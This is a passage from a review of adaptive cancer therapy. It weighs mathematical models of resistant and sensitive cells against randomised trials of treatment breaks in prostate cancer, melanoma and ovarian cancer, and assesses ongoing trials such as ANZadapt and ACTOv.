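where C is the number of stem cells, D is the number of ordinary cells, λ is how often a stem cell divides, and p is the chance that it produces two stem cells.

Everything on the right-hand side is positive, so the number of resistant cells can only rise. Ordinary cells still slow that rise, because a larger D makes the fraction in brackets smaller. This model therefore also gives a reason to keep sensitive cells alive, but it rules out the near-extinction of resistant cells that Zhang and colleagues inferred. In the model, resistant cells increase slowly in men who kept responding. Brady-Nicholls and colleagues report that it fits the men's PSA accurately with two adjustable values per man, as many as the 2022 model used.

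The two models can disagree sharply about a single man. The 2022 fit gave patient 1004 the second-highest share of resistant cells in the adaptive group, and scans showed progression at 11 months. Brady-Nicholls and Enderling (2022), in *Range-Bounded Adaptive Therapy in Metastatic Prostate Cancer*, used the stem-cell model to simulate his PSA and predicted that he would respond for more than ten years. A cancer can spread without raising PSA, so the prediction may not be wrong about his PSA, but it would have been a poor guide to his disease. Brady-Nicholls and Enderling called for a formal comparison of models with different mechanisms of resistance before anyone tests their proposed schedule in patients.

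### Predicting outcomes from the first cycle

A model that describes the past well may still predict badly, so forecasting how a man will do from his first few months of treatment is a harder test. Brady-Nicholls and colleagues tried this in 2021. They fitted the stem-cell model to each man's cycles so far, then used the changes seen in other men to generate 100 possible versions of his next cycle. If PSA progressed in enough of those versions, they predicted resistance.

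These predictions were right 78% of the time, or 81% when the researchers also took new metastases into account. With metastases included, they were right for 50% of the progressions and 92% of the cycles without one. These percentages are consistent with 32 predictions covering 8 progressions. If so, the rise from 78% to 81% is one more correct prediction, and always predicting that the man would keep responding would have been right in 24 of the 32 cases, or 75%.

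Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues reported stronger results in *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer* (JAMA Oncology, August 2026). They used a model of competing sensitive and resistant cells to turn PSA readings from the first cycle into an "adaptive therapy score", and tested it on records from two earlier trials. The records covered 40 men with castration-sensitive cancer on intermittent androgen deprivation in one trial and 13 men with metastatic castration-resistant cancer on adaptive abiraterone in the other.

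| | 40 men on intermittent androgen deprivation | 13 men on adaptive abiraterone |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio for progression with a higher score | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.31 to 0.76 | 0.16 to 1.07 |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.07 |

In the abiraterone group, the score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with time to progression, but with only 13 men, the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.9. Higher scores were also associated with longer survival in that group, while common measures such as the lowest PSA and the PSA doubling time were not associated with survival. LabMedica's *mathematical biomarkers use routine blood tests to guide adaptive prostate cancer therapy* reports that the researchers want larger studies that follow new patients before doctors use the score.

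The score may well prove useful, but it could work even if sensitive cells did not suppress resistant ones. A man whose PSA falls quickly on treatment and climbs slowly off it probably has a cancer that is easier to control on any schedule. Gallagher and colleagues had no men on continuous dosing for comparison, so they could not test whether men with high scores benefit from breaks or simply do well on any schedule. The score also predicted outcomes in the first group, whose breaks were not designed to preserve sensitive cells as competitors.

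Other first-cycle measures are promising as predictors, but they don't measure competition directly. In an ongoing Moffitt trial of men with castration-sensitive cancer, Gallaher and Anderson found that a high average ratio of PSA to testosterone during the first cycle may identify men whose cancer will progress early.

### How much a PSA record can reveal

The disagreement between models reflects a general problem called identifiability, which is whether the data are enough to determine a model's parameters or whether quite different values would fit equally well. Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, using data from an earlier trial of intermittent androgen deprivation. Of 109 men, 85 had enough PSA readings, and the researchers could fit their model to 73.

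In their model, a sensitive cell crowds a resistant cell exactly as much as another resistant cell does. Resistant cells' only disadvantage is that they grow more slowly. The model has no competition coefficient close to α = 6, yet it could describe most of these men's records.

Zhang and colleagues reported only the best-fitting parameter values for each man, but Browning and colleagues looked for the full range of values compatible with his record. They also allowed for PSA being an unreliable measure of the tumour. In one simulation, PSA stayed about 20% below its expected level for several months although the tumour did not change size. One man's best fit predicted that he would never relapse, but his chance of relapse was 35% when the full range of values was considered. The average chance across all the men was 43%.

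The researchers simulated both schedules for patients who would eventually progress, and adaptive therapy delayed progression in about 95% of cases. They point out that this advantage "follows directly" from the model's ecological assumptions. The same applies to the Moffitt team's prediction that every control would have done better on adaptive therapy. With α at 6, keeping sensitive cells alive has a strong benefit in the model, so its simulations cannot be independent evidence that keeping them alive works.

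Browning and colleagues also showed that a wrong model can fit the data well. They generated artificial PSA records for a patient on adaptive therapy whose resistant cells grew half as fast on the drug as off it. They then fitted a model in which the drug had no effect on resistant cells. Despite the good fit, the model's predictions for continuous dosing and for fixed cycles were unreliable.

This is because the fitted growth rate is roughly an average over time on and off the drug. If such a patient takes the drug half the time, the fit gives his resistant cells about 75% of their drug-free growth rate. On continuous dosing they would actually grow at 50% of that rate, so the model would overestimate their growth rate by half and make continuous dosing look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against this by fitting men on both schedules together, but that helps only if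 the men share the same parameters.

While resistant cells are rare they contribute little to PSA, so a PSA record gives little information about how fast they grow. Browning and colleagues proved that in their model this information shrinks with the square of the resistant share, so a tumour with 1% resistant cells gives about a hundredth as much as one with 10%. PSA records are therefore least informative about resistant cells in the men for whom adaptive therapy worked best. Patient 1012's record, for example, would look much the same whether his resistant cells had nearly died out or had stayed rare.

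## What have randomised trials of pausing cancer drugs found?

The large randomised trials have not found that pausing a cancer drug helps patients live longer. In the largest trial in metastatic prostate cancer, men who took breaks from androgen deprivation died slightly sooner on average, though chance could explain the difference. In melanoma, breaks on a fixed timetable seem to have made the cancer progress sooner.

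These trials tested intermittent therapy, whose breaks are not designed to keep drug-sensitive cells alive to compete with resistant ones, so they are only indirect evidence about adaptive therapy. But they show what happens when doctors interrupt a drug that is still working, and unlike the Moffitt pilot, they assigned patients to the breaks at random.

### SWOG 9346: breaks in metastatic disease

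*Intermittent versus Continuous Androgen Deprivation in Prostate Cancer* (Hussain, Tangen and colleagues, 2013) reports on SWOG 9346, a trial that enrolled 3,040 men with newly diagnosed metastatic, castration-sensitive prostate cancer between 1995 and 2008. The researchers hoped that restoring androgens before the cancer progressed would keep it dependent on them for longer. In one earlier animal experiment, intermittent treatment had almost tripled the average time to castration resistance, but in another, in rats, it had controlled tumours less well than castration.

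Every man began with seven months of continuous treatment, usually goserelin, which stops the testicles making testosterone, and bicalutamide, which blocks the androgen receptor. A man could go on to the randomised stage only if his PSA was then no higher than 4 nanograms per millilitre and not rising. The team randomly assigned 1,749 men and analysed the 1,535 who were eligible, 765 on continuous and 770 on intermittent therapy. Men in the intermittent group followed these rules:

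- They stopped treatment straight away and had a PSA test every month.
- They restarted when PSA reached 20, or its original level if that was below 20. A doctor could also restart treatment at a PSA of 10 or when symptoms appeared.
- Each new course lasted seven months. If PSA was again 4 or lower, they took another break, and if not, they stayed on treatment.

Median survival after random assignment was 5.1 years with intermittent therapy and 5.8 years with continuous therapy. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.23.

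SWOG 9346 was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is no more than slightly less effective than the standard one. Researchers choose in advance the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the margin, and the new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin. The margin in this trial was a hazard ratio of 1.20, and the interval reached 1.23, so intermittent therapy failed. Even with 928 deaths, it could have passed only if the estimated hazard ratio had been about 1.08 or lower.

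The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove that breaks shorten life. Hussain and colleagues call the result inconclusive, but add that nearly all of the interval favours continuous therapy and that breaks may compromise survival. In a summary from the Rogel Cancer Center, Hussain said that intermittent therapy was "certainly not better" and that "we cannot even call it comparable".

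The margin allowed a larger loss of survival than the team had planned for. They had expected a median survival of 35 months, at which a ratio of 1.20 means losing about seven months. The men lived much longer than expected, so the same ratio meant losing about a year, which Hussain and colleagues say they would not accept in a trial designed today. The survival curves also took four to five years to separate, so a shorter trial would probably have missed the difference.

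Men in the intermittent group of SWOG 9346 spent a median of 47% of their time on treatment, close to the share of abiraterone that men took in the pilot. Men can therefore take about half as much drug for years without any sign of longer survival. The trial also shows how strongly an early PSA response can select men with a good outlook. Men who were randomly assigned to a group lived for a median of about six years from enrolment. Those who never reached that stage, mostly because their PSA had stayed too high or they had not completed the first course, lived for a median of 1.7 years. The same kind of selection weakened the pilot's comparison with COU-AA-302.

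The breaks had some benefits. Three months after random assignment, the share of men reporting erectile dysfunction had fallen by 7 percentage points in the intermittent group and risen by 2 in the continuous group. The intermittent group also scored about 3 points better on a 100-point scale of mental health, though the men knew which treatment they were getting, so some of this difference may have come from relief at being on a break. Vitality and physical functioning did not differ significantly between the groups at three months, and similar proportions of each group had severe side effects from treatment.

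Hussain and colleagues write that none of the later differences met their threshold for significance, but their table shows a 10-point difference in erectile dysfunction at nine months, with a p-value below 0.001. By 15 months, 78% of the intermittent group had restarted treatment, and most of the advantage had gone.

### The Crook trial: rising PSA after radiotherapy

In *Intermittent Androgen Suppression for Rising PSA Level after Radiotherapy*, Crook, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2012) studied men at an earlier stage, with rising PSA after radiotherapy but no detectable metastases. Men in the intermittent group took treatment for eight months at a time, stopped if their PSA was below 4, and restarted when it passed 10.

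| | SWOG 9346 | Crook trial |
|---|---|---|
| Men randomly assigned | 1,749 (1,535 analysed) | 1,386 |
| Median survival, intermittent | 5.1 years | 8.8 years |
| Median survival, continuous | 5.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Hazard ratio for death | 1.10 (90% interval 0.99 to 1.23) | 1.02 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.21) |
| Non-inferiority margin | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Margin met? | No | Yes |

Intermittent therapy passed the test in this trial, and the men also reported fewer hot flashes, less fatigue and better sexual function. However, Hussain and colleagues note that only 41% of the deaths were from prostate cancer. Deaths from other causes, which the schedule may barely affect, pull the hazard ratio towards 1 and make the test easier to pass. More men died of prostate cancer in the intermittent group (120) than in the continuous group (94), a difference that could be due to chance but is in the same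 direction as in SWOG 9346. The margin was also wide, since a hazard ratio of 1.25 would mean losing about 1.8 years of median survival.

One result did favour the breaks. Men on intermittent therapy took longer to develop castration-resistant cancer (hazard ratio 0.80). But doctors can only detect this resistance while testosterone is low, so a man on a break had to restart treatment before they could record it. That delay biases the result in favour of breaks, and the pilot's rule on progression has the same bias.

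For men without metastases, intermittent therapy is a reasonable way to get some relief from side effects, but the trial gives little reason to think it controls the cancer better than continuous therapy.

### Did the first course of treatment last too long?

The Moffitt team had to explain why its breaks should work when those in SWOG 9346 had not. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues argued that the long first course of treatment, called induction, had removed nearly all of the sensitive cells, leaving too few to hold back the resistant ones once the breaks began. Intermittent therapy would then do no better than continuous therapy, which is how the team read the trial's result. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues extended the argument to the Crook trial, whose eight-month intervals they considered too long.

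Both papers state that induction in SWOG 9346 lasted eight months. It lasted seven, according to the trial's report, and the Moffitt team used the correct figure in a later paper. The one-month error makes little difference to the argument.

The explanation follows from the team's model, in which resistant cells do better the longer treatment continues. Men in SWOG 9346 started with a median PSA of just over 40 and had to reach 4 or lower before their first break, a fall of at least 90% for a typical man. In the pilot, a fall of 50% was enough. Every later course in SWOG 9346 also lasted seven months, so any overtreatment would have recurred in each cycle.

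But the team published this explanation four years after the trial's results. It was easy to find a feature of SWOG 9346 that would make the model match a known result, and the team could have chosen others, such as the PSA level for restarting treatment. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their simulations "predicted" the outcome, but this was a fit to a result they already knew.

The simulation also differed from the trial. Zhang and colleagues simulated a long first course of abiraterone followed by further doses at preset times, whereas men in SWOG 9346 restarted treatment according to their PSA. The simulation also modelled castration-resistant cancer, in which men stay castrated during breaks from abiraterone. In SWOG 9346 the breaks were from castration, so testosterone could return and stimulate any cell that still responded to it, including cells that had survived treatment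 by making extra copies of the androgen receptor.

Another problem is that a shortage of sensitive cells would explain equal survival in the two groups, which the trial did not show. Most of the confidence interval falls on the side of breaks shortening life. If they do, the shortage would explain why breaks failed to help but not why they did harm.

The best evidence against the explanation comes from Moffitt's own later trial in castration-sensitive disease. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) shortened induction to preserve sensitive cells. Men took a drug to suppress testosterone for 12 to 16 weeks, along with abiraterone or a related drug for at most 12 weeks. PSA still fell by more than 90% in all 16 men whose results the team could evaluate, to a median of 0.09. In SWOG 9346, by contrast, about 65% of the men still had a PSA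 above 0.2 after seven months on older drugs.

In their 2022 report on the pilot, Zhang and colleagues took the fall in PSA to the normal range in SWOG 9346 as confirmation that sensitive cells were nearly extinct. By that standard, the shorter course with stronger drugs removed them at least as thoroughly. But if many sensitive cells survive while making little PSA, a low PSA doesn't show that they were gone after either treatment.

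If long induction were the main reason intermittent therapy failed, trials with shorter inductions should have done better. *Intermittent versus continuous androgen deprivation* (Botrel, Clark and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 randomised trials with 6,419 patients. Most of the trials used inductions of about three to six months. When Hussain and colleagues published the results of SWOG 9346 in 2013, they knew of no trial in which intermittent therapy had improved survival.

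One of the larger trials was FinnProstate VII, in which half of the men enrolled had metastatic disease. *EORTC 2238 “De-Escalate”*, a paper on a newer trial, reports the FinnProstate VII results. After 24 weeks of treatment, the researchers took 554 men whose PSA had fallen far enough and randomly assigned them to intermittent or continuous treatment. In the intermittent group, 43% died of prostate cancer, compared with 47% in the continuous group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

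This is only modest evidence against the Moffitt explanation, because even three months may be too long under the model. Zhang and colleagues made the same objection to other trials with six-month first courses. A proper test would randomly assign men to short or long first courses and compare how well the breaks worked. ANZadapt, described in the Anticancer Fund's *Adaptive therapy in metastatic prostate cancer*, comes closer than the older trials because it compares the pilot's 50% rule with continuous dosing.

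The Moffitt team is right that SWOG 9346 does not refute adaptive therapy, because the two schedules are very different. But the induction-period explanation is a hypothesis, and it is not evidence that shorter courses work.

### S1320: fixed breaks in melanoma

Laboratory work had made melanoma seem a promising cancer in which to try treatment breaks. About half of melanomas have a mutation in a gene called BRAF that keeps a growth signal switched on. Drugs can block the signal at the BRAF protein or at MEK, the next protein in the chain. Melanoma cells that had become resistant to the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib grew poorly when researchers took the drug away. In mice, four weeks on the drug and two weeks off kept tumours sensitive for longer than continuous dosing.

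Algazi, Othus and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous versus intermittent BRAF and MEK inhibition in patients with BRAF-mutated melanoma*, tested the idea in a phase 2 trial, S1320. Patients with advanced melanoma took the BRAF inhibitor dabrafenib and the MEK inhibitor trametinib continuously for eight weeks. The team then randomly assigned the 206 patients whose cancer had not progressed either to stay on both drugs or to repeat a cycle of three weeks off and five weeks on.

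Median progression-free survival was 5.5 months with treatment breaks and 9.0 months without them. The researchers had hoped that breaks would extend it by half. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 1.36 (80% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.66).

Algazi and colleagues call this difference statistically significant because the p-value, about 0.06, was below the threshold of 0.2 they had set in advance. Researchers sometimes use such a loose threshold in phase 2 trials so that they need fewer patients. A conventional 95% interval would run from about 0.99 to 1.86, so the breaks probably did harm, but this is not certain. Median overall survival was 29.2 months in both groups.

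Part of the difference may come from when patients had their scans. The plan was to scan everyone while they were taking the drugs, and to confirm any progression found during a break with a second scan on treatment. But 12 of the 101 patients in the intermittent group left the trial treatment because an unscheduled scan during a break showed growth, without having the recommended second scan. Some of their tumours might have shrunk again once they restarted the drugs. This bias makes intermittent treatment look worse, the opposite of the effect of the pilot's rule.

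A smaller randomised trial, *Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma*, had a result in the same direction. In it, 70 patients took vemurafenib and the MEK inhibitor cobimetinib, either with breaks or on the standard schedule. Median progression-free survival was 6.9 months with breaks and 16.2 months on the standard schedule (p = 0.079). Overall survival did not differ significantly. Neither trial is conclusive alone, but together they make it unlikely that these fixed schedules of breaks delay progression.

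Algazi and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the failure. Trametinib has a half-life of about four days, so it stays in the body well into a three-week break and may weaken the effect of stopping. The timing of the break may also matter. Slow-dividing cells that only tolerate the drugs appear before fully resistant ones, and stopping treatment harms the resistant cells but helps the tolerant ones grow. When the break began after only eight weeks, most of the surviving cells may still have been tolerant.

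S1320 does not rule out adaptive therapy in melanoma, because every patient in the intermittent group followed the same timetable regardless of how the tumour was responding. But its result is a reason for caution about extending the idea from one drug to another on the basis of laboratory evidence. The idea that resistant cells are at a disadvantage without the drug had better direct support in melanoma than for abiraterone, where the Moffitt team assumed it, yet breaks in treatment still did not help. Whether a pause helps can depend on how the cells resist the drug, how quickly it leaves the body and how fast the tumour grows during the break.

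A supporter of adaptive therapy could again blame the initial period of continuous treatment, since about three-quarters of the tumours in S1320 had shrunk substantially. That may be correct, but the same defence would apply to almost any trial in which patients first respond well to treatment.

### Stopping the newer hormone drugs

SWOG 9346 began long before doctors routinely added abiraterone or a related drug to androgen deprivation, so its results may not apply to men treated today. A-DREAM, a phase 2 trial whose results were presented in 2026, tested stopping these combinations but had no comparison group. According to CancerNetwork's *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC* (2026), 78 men with metastatic castration-sensitive cancer stopped all hormone treatment. They had taken androgen deprivation for 18 to 24 months and abiraterone or a related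 drug for at least 12, and their PSA was below 0.2. They were to restart treatment if their PSA reached 5, scans showed progression or the cancer caused symptoms.

After 18 months, 45 of the 78 men (57.7%) were still off treatment, and 32 of those had recovered their testosterone. The median time off treatment was 24.5 months. Two years into the trial, an estimated 81% of the men were alive without progression on scans, though these data are immature.

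This is a long time to be off treatment, but these men had responded unusually well. The result does not show whether stopping made their cancer progress sooner, because nobody knows when it would have progressed on continuous treatment. It is also weak evidence about competition between cells, because A-DREAM stopped treatment only after almost two years and a very deep response, when the Moffitt model predicts that few sensitive cells would remain. The breaks may have been long simply because these men had few cancer cells of any kind left.

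LIBERTAS, a phase 3 trial, will provide a randomised comparison. It pauses only androgen deprivation, while men in both groups keep taking apalutamide, which blocks the androgen receptor. *ERLEADA*, a page from the drug's maker, J&J Innovative Medicine, reports that 420 patients enrolled and 272 reached the randomised stage, which required a PSA below 0.2 after six months on both treatments. Men assigned to breaks restart androgen deprivation if their PSA passes 10 (or returns to its starting level, if that was lower), if it doubles in less than six months, or if symptoms appear or worsen.

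The trial has two main outcomes, progression on scans and the burden of hot flashes after 18 months. The share of patients who had hot flashes rose from 61% to 86% during the first six months of treatment. LIBERTAS was still under way in February 2026, according to *Impact of baseline hot flashes on sleep metrics during initial treatment* (2026). The European De-Escalate trial is also retesting intermittent therapy with the newer drugs. If either trial finds that breaks are safe, many men could spend less time on treatment, whether or not sensitive cells hold resistant ones back.

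## What have later adaptive trials shown, and what is still running?

Two randomised trials, ANZadapt in prostate cancer and ACTOv in ovarian cancer, are comparing adaptive therapy with standard dosing, but neither has reported results. The main new evidence since the pilot comes from a second Moffitt trial, which had encouraging early results but no control group.

### Moffitt's trial in castration-sensitive disease

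The second trial (NCT03511196) tested adaptive therapy in men whose cancer still responded to androgen deprivation. During breaks, the men stopped androgen deprivation as well as abiraterone or a related drug, so their testosterone could recover.

A man could enrol once the first course, of 12 to 16 weeks, had lowered his PSA by more than 75%. He then stopped all treatment. The clinic measured his PSA and testosterone every six weeks and scanned him every 18 weeks. If PSA or scans showed progression, his testosterone level decided what he restarted, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2022 phase 1b paper:

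| Testosterone (ng/dl) | Treatment restarted |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | The testosterone-suppressing drug only |
| 50 to 100 | Abiraterone or a related drug, plus the testosterone-suppressing drug if PSA had not halved after six weeks |
| Below 50 | Both |

He stopped again once his PSA had halved, and left the trial only if scans showed progression while he was taking both drugs.

Men restarted treatment much earlier than in the pilot. The median PSA was 8.5 before treatment and 0.09 after the first course. A man with both values would meet the definition of PSA progression, and so restart treatment, at about 2.1, a quarter of his original level. Under the pilot's rule he would have waited until 8.5. Restarting early is cautious, but it gives the sensitive cells less time to grow back, so the trial is a weak test of whether they suppress resistant ones.

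By August 2022, after a median follow-up of 26 months, two of the 16 evaluable men had progressed on scans during treatment, both 28 months after their first dose. PSA had progressed during treatment in four men, including those two, in one case after only 12.4 months. Eight men had spent less than 40% of the time on treatment. Two men whose tumours had disappeared on scans stayed off treatment for more than a year, even though their testosterone had recovered quickly. Side effects were mostly mild and improved or cleared up during treatment breaks.

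Blood tests for tumour DNA in the two men whose scans showed progression found a mutated androgen receptor in one and extra copies of the receptor gene in the other. Their resistant cells probably still relied on androgen signals, unlike the androgen-independent cells in the Moffitt model. If so, the testosterone that returned during treatment breaks could have helped the resistant cells grow. Two cases are too few to show that this happened, but the original pilot avoided the risk by keeping men castrated throughout.

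In a later update, Gallaher and Anderson reported that six of the 16 men had progressed and that the trial had not reached its median time to progression. Six out of 16 is 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 65%, so the true share could already have been above half. In an October talk, *Adaptive therapy trials for metastatic prostate cancer*, Zhang (2025) gave a median follow-up of six years and said the trial had still not reached its median progression-free survival. Adding the 38 months since August 2022 to the earlier 26 gives a little over five years, so the six-year figure may be rounded up or counted differently.

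Five or six years is a long time for metastatic cancer, but these men had a better outlook than most. In 12 of the 16, the cancer had come back after earlier treatment and had not already spread at diagnosis, and all 16 had responded very well to the first course. Men can also do well for years on continuous treatment. The *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of ANZUP, a cancer trials group in Australia and New Zealand, gives a median survival of 8.0 years for men in a large randomised trial who took the androgen receptor blocker enzalutamide with androgen deprivation. Survival and time to progression are different measures, but given that figure, a long-running group of 16 can prove little by itself.

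The trial's measure of success, the share of men still on the study 12 months after their first dose, was also too easy to meet. The trial counted a man as evaluable only after at least 12 months of treatment under the protocol, which, taken literally, made success certain. The rule may have mattered little in practice, because the safety analysis included only one additional man, who had withdrawn after refusing to restart his testosterone-suppressing injections.

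The trial shows that some men can stop all hormone treatment for long periods without rapid progression, and that doctors can use testosterone as well as PSA to decide what to restart. It cannot show whether the men's cancers progressed later than they would have on continuous treatment. The claim in Zhang's abstract that the two Moffitt trials "confirmed" improved outcomes is too strong.

Moffitt opened a successor trial (NCT06734130) in January 2025. The team uses a mathematical model of each man's first cycle to choose a personal threshold for stopping treatment, instead of stopping everyone's at a 50% fall in PSA. By late October 2025, 11 of a planned 25 men had enrolled.

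### ANZadapt: a randomised test of the 50% rule

ANZadapt (NCT05393791) tests the pilot's schedule, also in metastatic castration-resistant cancer. Leiden University Medical Center and ANZUP planned to enrol 168 men, half in the Netherlands and half in Australia and New Zealand. Each man and his doctor choose abiraterone or enzalutamide, and the investigators then randomly assign him to adaptive or continuous dosing. If he cannot tolerate the drug, he can switch to the other but keeps the same schedule.

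The adaptive group follows the pilot's published rule, pausing the drug when PSA has more than halved and restarting it when PSA returns to its original level. The men have a PSA test every month and scans every 12 weeks.

Men are randomly assigned before the first dose, so they don't have to respond to the drug, or survive several months without progression, before they can join. This removes the pilot's main sources of bias. However, the men and their doctors still know which schedule they are following, and the investigators were not neutral about the outcome. When the trial had recruited 29 men, the study chair, Craig Gedye, wrote in an ANZUP newsletter (2024) that it was fantastic to "finally be proving the survival benefit" of evolutionary therapy.

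Recruitment was slow at first, probably in part because the trial excludes anyone who has already taken abiraterone or a similar drug, and many men now take one before their cancer becomes castration-resistant. The original protocol also required a PSA of at least 10. Hospitals reported that this kept suitable patients out, so the team lowered the minimum to 2 in April 2024.

At the end of March 2026, ANZUP still listed the trial as recruiting. By August, its *ANZadapt* page listed the trial as in follow-up, which suggests that enrolment in Australia and New Zealand had closed. A copy of the registration on the trial-listing website BiotechHunter gives November 2027 as the expected completion date for the main results.

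### What counts as failure in ANZadapt

The main outcome is time to treatment failure while on treatment. A copy of the registration on Clinical Trials Finder defines failure as death from any cause, or at least two of three events while a man is taking the drug: progression on scans, PSA progression and clinical progression. PSA progression counts only after at least eight weeks of uninterrupted treatment.

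As in the pilot, progression during a break does not count as failure. The man restarts the drug, and if his PSA is still below its original level, the level at the restart becomes his new baseline. This gives men on adaptive therapy a small advantage even if the schedule does not help them.

Suppose two men's cancers become fully resistant and progress on both PSA and scans at month 16. If one man is on continuous dosing, his failure is counted that month. If the other is on a break, he restarts the drug, and because of the eight-week rule and the 12-week gap between scans, his failure might not be counted until month 18 or 19. If half the adaptive group were on a break when their cancers progressed, the average delay would be a little over a month, equivalent to a hazard ratio of about 0.93. That delay is too short to explain a large difference between the groups.

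Tumours that grow during a break and shrink again on the drug could cause a larger distortion, because the main outcome ignores that growth. The secondary outcomes should help, because they include progression-free survival on scans and overall survival, and the trial's entry in the Dutch registry (Onderzoek met Mensen, 2022) does not restrict either to time on treatment. They also include quality of life, which the pilot did not measure.

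### What 168 men can show

The number of men who reach treatment failure decides how small an effect the trial can detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs about

31.4 / (ln HR)²

failures, where HR is the true hazard ratio. The next table applies this formula to four possible effects. The last column assumes that failure occurs at a constant rate and that the median on continuous dosing is 16.5 months, the time to progression or death in COU-AA-302.

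| True hazard ratio | Failures needed | Median on adaptive therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 55 | 35 months |
| 0.60 | 120 | 27.5 months |
| 0.70 | 247 | 23.6 months |
| 0.80 | 631 | 20.6 months |

If all 168 men joined ANZadapt at a steady rate up to mid-2026, treatment might have failed in about 115 of them by November 2027. The trial could then reliably detect a hazard ratio of about 0.59 or lower. Even if treatment eventually failed in every man, the trial could reliably detect only a hazard ratio of about 0.65 or lower.

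The first row of the table is roughly the pilot's result, using the lower median of 30.4 months for adaptive therapy and 14.3 months for continuous dosing. ANZadapt would almost certainly detect that effect if it applied to every man in the trial. But men whose PSA never halves take the drug continuously in both groups, so the schedule can't help them. If 60% of men respond and only they get the benefit the pilot suggested, the overall hazard ratio would be roughly 0.64, and the chance of a significant result would fall to about two in three.

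The best result for adaptive therapy would be a longer time to treatment failure (the main outcome), later progression on scans, including those taken during treatment breaks, and survival at least as good as on continuous dosing. If only time to treatment failure improved, the drug would have stayed useful for longer, but there would be no clear evidence that patients did better.

A hazard ratio close to 1 would be hard to interpret. With 115 failures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.69 to 1.44. That would count against an effect as large as the pilot's, but it would be consistent with a modest benefit or a serious harm. Some doctors might still like getting similar results with half the drug, but showing that adaptive therapy raises the failure rate by no more than 25% would require about 630 failures, far more than ANZadapt can provide.

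The definition of failure slightly favours adaptive therapy, so a clearly shorter time to failure on that schedule would be strong evidence against it. The Dutch registry entry calls a worse outcome "very unlikely", citing the theory and earlier non-randomised studies. The melanoma trial S1320 is a reason to be less confident, since laboratory evidence had supported treatment breaks in that case too.

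ANZadapt may also provide better evidence about why the schedule works, if it does. The investigators collect blood for tumour DNA at the start and every 12 weeks. If sensitive cells suppress resistant ones, DNA carrying resistance mutations should level off or fall during breaks and rise later than in men treated continuously. This pattern would be more direct evidence than a model fitted to PSA. However, some men may have too little tumour DNA in their blood to measure, and not every resistant cell carries a recognisable mutation.

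### ACTOv: adjusting the dose in ovarian cancer

ACTOv tests a different form of adaptive therapy, in which doctors adjust the dose of carboplatin instead of stopping and restarting the drug. *Study protocol for Adaptive ChemoTherapy for Ovarian cancer (ACTOv)* (Mukherjee, Hockings and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised phase 2 trial in women with relapsed ovarian cancer that is still sensitive to platinum drugs. Their cancer must have progressed at least six months after the start of their last cycle of platinum chemotherapy.

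Doctors track the tumour by measuring CA125, a protein that many ovarian cancers release into the blood. They lower the dose if CA125 has fallen by more than 25% and raise it if CA125 has risen by more than 25%, according to *Enabling Evolutionary Therapy in Metastatic Cancer Lacking Serum Biomarkers* (Molnárová, Mulders and colleagues, 2025). For example, a woman whose level was 400 would get less carboplatin next time if it fell below 300 and more if it rose above 500.

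This is close to the dose-adjusting rule that worked better than skipping doses in Moffitt's breast cancer mice. But the trial's comparison may share a weakness with the earlier carboplatin experiments in mice. The control group receives six standard doses, one every three weeks. If women on adaptive therapy continue carboplatin for longer, a better result could come from longer treatment rather than competition between cells.

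ACTOv is also small. Anticancer Fund's *First patients for trial that investigates adaptive treatment for ovarian cancer* gives a target of 80 women at nine UK hospitals. By the formula above, the trial could detect only a hazard ratio of about 0.53 or lower even with 80 events, though phase 2 trials sometimes accept weaker evidence than the usual 5% threshold. Recruitment began in March 2023, and Target Ovarian Cancer's *ACTOv* page still listed the trial as open in 2026.

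### What has slowed adoption

Adaptive therapy remains experimental more than a decade after the pilot opened. Moffitt has also started trials in melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) and rhabdomyosarcoma (a soft-tissue cancer). But in May 2025, *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues, 2025) listed only two trials outside the United States, ANZadapt and ACTOv.

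Soboleva and colleagues blame part of the delay on medical culture. They argue that doctors distrust mathematical models and ideas from outside medicine, and rely largely on randomised trials when deciding whether to trust a new treatment. Relying on randomised trials is sensible caution, given how much the pilot's result depends on its controls. Distrust of models seems a poor explanation for the slow uptake of the 50% rule, because a doctor needs only a PSA test to follow it. It could matter more for schedules like the one in Moffitt's newest trial, where a model is used to set the threshold.

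Many cancers have no blood marker as convenient as PSA or CA125, so doctors rely on scans, usually about three months apart. The standard rules for reading scans, RECIST, fit adaptive therapy badly. They define progression as growth of at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, from the smallest total diameter since treatment began. If a patient's tumours shrink from 100 mm to 50 mm and then grow back to 60 mm during a planned break, they count as progressing, although they are still well below their original size.

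The same rules can also miss real growth. Molnárová and colleagues built a computer model of one lung cancer patient with seven tumours. When they measured the diameters of only one to three tumours, they sometimes detected progression 270 days later than when they measured the total volume of all seven. A 20% increase in a tumour's diameter is about a 73% increase in its volume, so a tumour can grow a lot before a scan crosses the threshold. We can't tell from one simulated patient how often such delays occur, but without a better measure, doctors could easily restart treatment too late.

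Patients also have to accept stopping a drug while it is working and letting the tumour grow, which can seem strange. Soboleva and colleagues note that researchers have not yet studied how patients feel about this. Some may be too anxious to stop, as the controls who declined to join the pilot perhaps were. Others may not want to start again, like the man who left Moffitt's second trial after his first break.

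## When does containing a tumour beat trying to eradicate it?

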